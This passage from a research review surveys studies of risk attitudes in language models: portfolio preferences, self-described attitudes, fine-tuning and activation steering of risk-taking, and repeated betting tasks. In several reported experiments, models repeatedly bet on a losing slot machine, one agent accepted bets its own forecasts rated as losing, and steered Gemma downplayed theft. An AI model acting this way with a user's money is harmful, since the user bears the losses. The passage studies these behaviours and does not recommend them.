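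Buchanan and Foster tried two other wordings of the question with the open models, one a compact list and the other in more neutral sentences. The table converts their estimates of β into the largest standard deviation at which each model would still prefer the 12% asset to the one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
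| Qwen 3 8B | 48% | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 42% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 215% | 35% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24% | 40% | 40% |

(The figures of 58% and 215% lie outside the tested range and mean only that the model would accept any spread in it.)

Most of the models changed moderately, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. But the compact list made Llama 3.1 8B, otherwise one of the most cautious models, practically risk-neutral, and Ministral was no longer the most cautious. The main result, that some models are nearly four times as risk-averse as others, therefore depends partly on the wording. The finding that models are cautious at all is much more robust, since β was positive for every model with every wording.

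But this result is well supported only for the kind of model tested. All twelve models ran without a reasoning mode, and some date from 2024. The result doesn't conflict with the nearly risk-neutral choices of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in small lotteries, because neither was in the sample.

### Asking a model to name its attitude

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it is risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models 180 times each whether risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse best described them as investors. Most were small open chat models from 2023, but the set also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers shuffled the options each time and dropped many smaller models that just repeated whichever option came last.

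The answers leaned toward risk aversion. Several models called themselves risk-averse more than 70% of the time, while a few gave mixed answers or tended to call themselves risk-loving. Some models often declined to answer, on the grounds that a language model has no attitude to risk.

The researchers then gave each model an imaginary $10 and asked 100 times how much it would put into an asset that would either double the investment or lose it all, with equal probability. The average investment ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b, a small model.

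The labels predicted these amounts to some extent. Models that called themselves risk-loving invested about $1.55 more of their $10 than the others did. With $100 the difference was about $16, and with $500 it was about $59. Each refusal to name an attitude was associated with about 1.2 cents less invested. A model that refused all 180 times would therefore invest roughly $2.18 less than one that always answered. The models' ranking by amount invested was fairly stable when the stakes rose (R² = 0.53 for $100 and 0.55 for $500). These patterns are based on a sample of 30 models, and repeated answers from the same model don't make that sample larger.

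The investment task can't measure degrees of risk aversion very well. Each dollar invested has an EV of 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $0 = $1, so investing gains nothing on average. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between all amounts, anyone even slightly risk-averse should invest nothing, and anyone even slightly risk-loving should invest everything. By this standard, a model that describes itself as risk-averse but invests $3 contradicts its own description, even though most models invest more.

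A better asset would multiply the investment by 2.5 when it succeeds. A risk-neutral chooser would then invest all $10, and someone with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would invest $1.67, so the amount a model invested would indicate how cautious it was.

The study shows that early chat models' descriptions of themselves were related to their choices in a simple task. It is now mainly of historical interest, because those models were far weaker than current ones and gave brief answers without being encouraged to reason.

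### Stated principles and particular choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared newer models' general statements with their choices in specific situations. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick between two principles, such as risk neutrality and risk aversion, wording each question in ten ways. They then gave the models scenarios in which each option matched one of the principles. Their main measure is the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often it chose the matching option.

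On six sets of questions about risk, the average difference was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. GPT-4.1's average includes one set with a difference of 1, where it always endorsed one principle and always chose according to the other. Without that set, its average would be 0.36.

These differences needn't mean that the models contradict themselves. The scenarios varied features such as the probability of success, and a risk-averse chooser should accept a gamble if it is good enough. Someone with r = 0.8 who says they are risk-averse would accept the 80% chance of $5 over a sure $3.50 but refuse it over a sure $3.90. If a study counted every accepted gamble as risk-neutral, this person would have a difference of 0.5 on those two questions, even though their description was correct and their choices were consistent. A fairer test would use the stated attitude to predict the sure amount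 at which the model stops accepting the gamble.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't be scored because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even when the prompt required a choice. It did choose in the concrete scenarios. Gu and colleagues attribute the neutral answers to training that teaches the model to avoid committing itself. But "it depends" is also a reasonable answer when a question about attitude to risk doesn't give the stakes and odds.

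Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when the questions explicitly allow such replies. They compared the values that 24 models endorsed in general, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the values the models favored in moral dilemmas. The study included no gambles, so its results apply to risk only by analogy.

The two rankings of values became much more similar when the general questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends" but the dilemmas still forced a choice. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

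Both changes come from which answers are counted, not from the models' values becoming more or less stable. The rankings use only decisive answers, so allowing neutral replies to the general questions removes the comparisons on which the model had no firm view. Between 48% and 100% of replies to these questions were neutral, depending on the model. Allowing neutral replies in the dilemmas as well removes so many answers that little remains to rank.

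The same could easily happen with questions about risk. A model that has to call itself risk-averse or risk-neutral may pick a label almost arbitrarily, and the label will then appear to conflict with its choices. When Payne let o3 say it was indifferent between options with equal EV, it did so every time, although it had always picked the certain option when it had to choose.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices into line with its ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

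### Training for ethics, and for a number

Training can unintentionally change a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang and colleagues took a version of Mistral 7B that had received little training in ethical behavior and trained it on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They had only about 180 examples in total and kept back a quarter of them for checking.

Before this training, the model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. Afterwards, it called itself risk-averse 98% of the time and invested less in the double-or-nothing asset. It also became more conservative when dividing money between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and a ten-year US government bond. Instructions to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

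If ordinary assistant training has a similar effect, it could help explain why all twelve models in the portfolio experiment were cautious, since all of them had been through it. The Mistral result alone does not establish this, because any small set of polite, careful answers might make a model more cautious, whatever its ethical content. Training on the same number of neutral examples would test that possibility. Running the portfolio questions on the open models' base versions would test the effect of assistant training more directly.

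Buchanan and Foster set out to give a model a particular attitude on purpose. They chose two target values of β for Llama 3.1 8B and calculated what the difference between its scores for A and B should be for each pair of assets:

target difference = κ(V_A − V_B)

Training then adjusted the model's weights to bring its scores closer to the targets. It also penalized the model for favoring an option because of its position, putting probability on anything other than the offered letters, or changing the odds between two assets when a worse third one appeared.

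| | β | κ | Score for identical assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.836 |
| Target β of 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.719 | 0.987 |
| Target β of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 0.994 |

The trained models came very close to their targets on pairs of assets not used in training. The nearly risk-neutral version missed its target by 13%, but the target was so small that the error makes no practical difference. This version would accept any standard deviation in the tested range to get 12% instead of 5%.

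The increase in κ mattered as much as the change in β. The fitted values imply that the original model would choose the 12% asset in the worked example only about 53% of the time, after correcting for position. After training, the nearly risk-neutral version would choose it 99.9% of the time.

The penalties also mattered. An earlier version of the nearly risk-neutral model, trained without most of them, reached the right β but scored only 0.61 for identical assets and chose the first one 57% of the time. Its odds also changed much more when a third asset appeared. The final version, which also used more training examples and a different scale, chose the first asset 49.9% of the time.

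Both targets made Llama less cautious, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same method can make a model more cautious. A more important limitation is that the test used the same kind of question as the training. The trained model may have learned only a formula for assets described by a return and a standard deviation, and might still turn down a good lottery. Giving it the earlier tests, with 50% chances of 20 tokens or coin flips for a gain or loss, would show how far the new attitude carries over.

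### Steering without training

A model's choices can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) added a direction to the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B, the technique that Tak and colleagues used to induce fear. Zhu and colleagues mainly studied how to find a direction that controls risk-taking.

The simplest of the three methods used the average difference between the model's activations for a list of words such as "gamble" and "danger" and its activations for a list of words such as "safety" and "guarantee". The other two started from the model's preferences among gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities.

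In one of these, Gemma stated the most it would pay for each gamble. In the other, it made a chain of 3,000 choices, each between two gambles. After each choice, the researchers kept the gamble it picked and replaced the other with a new random one, so the gambles it preferred remained most often. They then mapped its preferences by counting how often the chain visited each region of possible gambles.

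To turn the model's preferences into a direction, the researchers asked it how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They then fitted a regression to predict the preferences from the activations and used the coefficients as the direction. Adding the direction was supposed to make the model take more risk, and subtracting it was supposed to make the model take less.

The directions based on prices and on choices both worked as intended in four classic problems, while the one based on words had little effect. A model's use of words about risk is apparently not closely tied to how it chooses, which gives some reason to doubt that a model's description of itself as "risk-averse" reflects whatever drives its choices.

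The four problems were as follows:

| Problem | Gamble | Sure amount | Higher EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 | gamble |
| Unlikely gain | 5% chance of $100 | $5 | tie |
| Likely loss | 80% chance of losing $4,000 | lose $3,000 | sure amount |
| Unlikely loss | 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | tie |

In two of the four problems, the options have equal expected value (EV), so steering toward caution can override EV only in the likely-gain problem, and steering toward risk can do so only in the likely-loss problem. Zhu and colleagues also used these four problems to choose the best layer of the network for each method, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would be on new problems.

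The direction also may not represent an attitude to risk. Any chooser who likes money will favor gambles with a high chance of $100, so the preferences used to find the direction reflect expected value (EV) as well as risk. The direction may partly represent how appealing a gamble is. Using only gambles with equal EV would rule this out. For instance, a sure $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100 both have an EV of $50, so a preference between them can't come from EV.

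The effects extended beyond gambles. Steering changed Gemma's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, and the direction based on choices was the most effective. When steered toward risk with this direction, the model completed a sentence about stealing a cable TV connection by calling it "a slightly more minor offense" than other kinds of theft. But steering worked best in an early layer (the 8th) for ratings and a late one (the 39th) for choices, so a developer might not be able to control both with a single adjustment.

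Gemma-2-9B was also in the portfolio experiment, where a quadratic utility function accounted for 91% of the variation in its scores. But Zhu and colleagues found that its map of preferred gambles did not resemble the patterns predicted by either expected utility theory or prospect theory. Quadratic utility is a form of expected utility, so the same model looked like an expected-utility maximizer with assets but not with lotteries. They compared the maps only by eye, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful about applying a value of β estimated from portfolios to other kinds of risk.

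Steering also lacks the numerical target that Buchanan and Foster's training provides. A developer who wanted a particular degree of caution would have to try different steering strengths and measure the result each time. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so customers of a commercial model would have to rely on its provider to apply it.

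## Repeated bets with feedback

In most of the experiments so far, the model made a choice and was never shown the outcome. An agent that manages a budget sees each result and can bet only what it has left. Choosing the option with the highest EV in every round can then lead to almost certain ruin, so a bettor may have good reason to choose differently. When models depart from EV in experiments, the cause is mostly something else.

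### The Kelly stake

Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet repeatedly, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each dollar bet on heads brings an expected profit of 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20, so someone who maximizes EV in each round bets everything. Expected wealth then grows by a factor of 1.2 a round and reaches $619 after ten rounds. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of ten straight wins is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The $619 is the average of a 0.6% chance of having $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

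*Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) notes that staking everything maximizes expected final wealth. A gambler who is risk-neutral about final wealth should therefore do it, but it is a poor policy for anyone who wants to have money left at the end.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a different goal in 1956, which is to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth per round is

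g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) − 0.4 / (1 − f) = 0, which gives f = 0.2

The Kelly stake is therefore 20% of current wealth. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays a profit of d per dollar staked, the same steps give f = p − (1 − p)/d. If the result is negative, the gambler should not bet.

The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 rounds.

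| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

Above a stake of about 39%, g is negative and wealth eventually shrinks toward zero, even though every bet has a positive EV. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) adds that even the full Kelly stake can bring unacceptably large losses along the way. Many gamblers therefore use a fraction of it. In this example, half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the full-Kelly growth rate.

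The Kelly stake is right for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but not for every risk-averse chooser. A chooser with r = 0.5, who would take a sure $3.50 over an 80% chance of $5, should stake about 38% on this coin, just below the stake at which growth stops.

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) reports an experiment in which 61 people bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and 18 of them staked everything on one flip. In interviews afterwards, the Kelly approach of betting a constant share of wealth seemed surprisingly unintuitive to the participants.

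A model that bets repeatedly may not maximize EV because it is sensibly avoiding ruin, because it has the odds wrong, or because recent wins and losses sway it. These causes are easiest to tell apart in games where ruin is impossible, or where the same action avoids ruin and maximizes EV.

### Learning the payoffs from results

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between the same two options 100 times. Ruin was impossible because the models had no budget to run out of. They didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what they had earned and what the other option would have paid. They were therefore learning from their own rounds rather than from a finished list of outcomes.

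Each model's earlier results appeared either only in the preceding chat messages or in a full summary given with every question. Forty copies of each model did each task in each setup, and 110 people did one task each.

| Task | Option A | Option B | EV of A | EV of B | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 0 for certain | 90% chance of +1, otherwise −10 | 0 | −0.1 | 74–90% | 71% |
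| Rare gain | 0 for certain | 90% chance of −1, otherwise +10 | 0 | 0.1 | 14–49% | 28% |
| Payoffs rise together | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 8 | 3 | 4 | 59–96% | 91% |
| Payoffs alternate | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 50–61% | 65% |

In the first two tasks, both models and people mostly chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it should. This is the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory, where people give too much weight to small stated probabilities.

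Unrepresentative samples explain only a little of this. In the rare-loss task, the −10 sometimes turns up less often than expected, so a player who always chose the option with the better average so far would pick the gamble about 39% of the time after 20 rounds and 45% after 100. The models chose it at least 74% of the time.

Horowitz and Plonsky found a simpler explanation: the models tended to pick whichever option had paid more in the previous round. Between 78% and 91% of their choices matched this rule, depending on the model and arrangement, compared with 67% of people's choices. Following the rule means picking the losing gamble in 90% of rounds, as often as GPT-4o mini did with the full summary. After the gamble paid −10, the models avoided it in the next round and then went back to it.

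People were least sensitive to a rare outcome three rounds after it happened, then gradually became more sensitive again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this pattern to a search for patterns in the outcomes, which the models showed no sign of. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, whether toward the gamble or away from it. Those who had avoided the gamble moved to it 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1.

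They also conclude that models underweight rare events more than people do. That is true of all four versions in the rare-loss task, but in the rare-gain task GPT-4o mini chose the better option more often than people did. In the chat version, where it chose that option 49% of the time, 92% of its choices fit a rule of staying after a positive payoff and switching after anything else. Since the safe option always pays 0 and the gamble usually pays −1, a model following this rule switches almost every round, so the 49% doesn't reflect a better estimate of the odds.

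The task with alternating payoffs shows most clearly how following the last result reduces earnings. In the chat version, both models' choices matched that rule every time. They picked each option about half the time, which earns an average of 3.75 a round, whereas always choosing B earns 4.5. With the full summary, Gemini slowly learned to prefer B.

The models depart from EV in these ways because they react so strongly to the latest result that they misjudge the payoffs. But they had to answer with a single character, which left them no room to average their results. In the Ge study, conversational models also did poorly with lists of past outcomes, whereas two of the three reasoning models changed little. Horowitz and Plonsky tested no reasoning models, so their result may not carry over to newer models.

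### Betting on a slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 to play a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. Each dollar bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, so the EV is −10 cents. The Kelly formula also gives a negative stake, 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05. Someone maximizing EV and someone worried about ruin should therefore both stop at once, and neither motive can explain why a model plays on. (By "addiction-like" the researchers mean a pattern of betting, not that a model feels craving.)

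In one version, every bet was $10. In the other, the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. The game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The researchers tested each version with 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional additions. One addition told the model to set its own target, another told it to maximize its reward, and a third suggested that there might be a hidden pattern. The other two stated the payout and the chance of winning.

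In a second game, the models chose from a menu that listed the odds. They could take their money and leave, or choose a 10% chance of 9 times their stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. Each gamble also loses 10% of the stake on average. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in bankruptcy.

| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, chosen bets | Menu, no target | Menu, own target |
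|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

Small fixed bets make bankruptcy unlikely in a short game, so the first two columns partly reflect the larger stakes. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for three models with the same maximum stake in both versions. Letting the models choose their stake still raised the bankruptcy rate, by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. But these prompts contained all five additions, and without any of them, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

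In a further experiment, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules fixed the bet at $70. When it could choose a new stake of up to $70 each round, it went bankrupt in 85%, although its average bet fell from about $68 to $31. Under the fixed rule, a first loss left it with $30, all of which would go on the next bet, and it usually stopped. When it could choose, it always bet again and played about 16 rounds on average. The option to bet less removed the immediate risk of bankruptcy but kept the model playing a game with negative expected value.

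### Why did the models keep playing?

Not knowing the odds doesn't seem to explain the bankruptcies in the slot machine, at least in the four models for which Lee and colleagues checked this. Only 8 of the 32 prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning, which a model needs to calculate the EV, but bankruptcy was no rarer with those prompts. Llama went bankrupt in 79% of those games, compared with 70% of the others.

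That comparison is a little unfair because prompts with both numbers also tended to contain more of the other additions. Among prompts with the same number of additions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated the odds. The information seems to have helped somewhat, but many games still ended in bankruptcy.

The models showed little sign of considering EV in their written reasons. Lee and colleagues searched these reasons for four kinds of language, such as talk of recovering losses, but did not count mentions of EV. None of the reasons quoted in their table of examples includes an EV calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which knew the payout in that game, wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses". In other games it read three or four straight losses as a "cold streak". These examples come from high-risk games, so they don't show how common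 such reasoning was.

People make similar mistakes. In the coin experiment, 41 of the 61 participants bet on tails at some point, and those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads.

Telling the models the conclusion had a larger effect than giving them the numbers. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game had a negative EV and that stopping at once would maximize EV. With stakes of up to $70, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the statement. Gemini and Gemma could evidently act on the EV once they were told about it, but Llama often kept playing.

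Reactions to losses are harder to measure. When models could choose their stake, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win. This is weak evidence that they were trying to win the money back, because the share can rise after a loss even if the bet stays the same. A model that loses $25 out of $100 and bets $25 again has gone from betting 25% of its balance to 33%. The average also counts every decrease as zero, so even random variation in stakes would produce a rise. Comparing dollar stakes at the same balance after a win and after a loss would provide better evidence.

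Chasing losses cannot explain every bankruptcy either. In games where Gemini chose its bets, about two fifths of the bankruptcies came on the first bet, before it had any losses to chase.

Setting a target raised bankruptcy in every model on the menu, possibly because it changed the objective. A player who has $100 and cares only about reaching $200 is certain to fail by leaving but might succeed by continuing to bet. Like the coach who is 15 points behind, this player has a reason to take risks that EV in dollars doesn't capture. But the models often raised their targets during play, and a player who keeps doing so has no point at which to stop. This happened in roughly 25% to 37% of games with the target instruction, counting only targets that a model stated outright.

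### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) set up a more realistic version of the problem, in which five models bet through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. The agents could write and run code, use data from earlier seasons and update their forecasts after each of 120 matchdays. Their instructions were to maximize the long-term growth of their money, which is the goal of the Kelly criterion, rather than EV. They had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a penny.

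Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Misjudged probabilities were the main cause. The bookmakers' prices included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no special knowledge loses about 5% of each stake on average. To make money, an agent has to estimate probabilities more accurately than the market does. All five models' estimates were less accurate than the market's on the bets they placed.

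The opening match of one Claude run shows how a sound staking rule can fail. Burnley, a newly promoted team, was playing the champions, Manchester City, and a £1 bet on Burnley would return £8 if it won. Claude's forecasting program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance, which implies an expected profit of £2.21 per pound staked. The full Kelly stake would have been about 32% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, £17 of its £220, and lost the bet. The market's odds put Burnley's chance at about 12%, and at that probability the Kelly stake is zero.

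This kind of error is hard to avoid, because an agent that looks for the largest apparent advantage tends to find the matches where its forecast is most wrong. In several runs, Claude recognized that its program was wrong about promoted teams but followed it anyway. This was partly obedience, because the researchers had told the agents to bet by rules and not by intuition, to keep them from using results they remembered from training.

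Cautious stakes limited the damage from a faulty test in Claude's most profitable run. The test showed a return of 9,858% for its strategy, but the run used quarter-Kelly stakes with a cap of 8% per bet and finished 21.5% ahead. Most models discussed the Kelly rule, but 9 of the 25 runs used no principled way of setting stakes. In seven, the agent wrote code for the Kelly stake but never used it when betting. One Kimi run put 98% of its remaining money on a single match because of a garbled command, so that bet does not reflect its attitude to risk.

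Reacting to losses can be sensible here, because a losing run is evidence that the forecasts are poor, whereas a loss on a slot machine with known odds carries no information. One Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that its forecasts were no better than the market's and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. That choice maximizes EV for a bettor without an advantage, so it need not reflect fear of ruin. One Gemini run chose to start accepting bets that, by its own forecasts, would lose up to 10% on average, and it went bankrupt.

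A single season is a small sample. The most successful human participant, who had two years of experience with football forecasts, made 5.1% on 39 bets, but by their own probability estimates had a 38% chance of losing money over the season. Resampling Claude's results produced a profit about a third of the time. The ranking of the better models is therefore uncertain, but the six ruined runs are hard to attribute to bad luck because the models could have bet pennies throughout.

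None of these three experiments offered a favorable bet with known odds, where maximizing EV and avoiding ruin lead to different stakes. The 60% coin is such a bet. A model that knows the odds would be responding to the risk of ruin if it staked about 20% of its balance when winnings carry over, but everything when each round starts with a fresh $100. If its stake at a given balance also depended on whether it won the last flip, it would be reacting to results that carry no information about the next flip.
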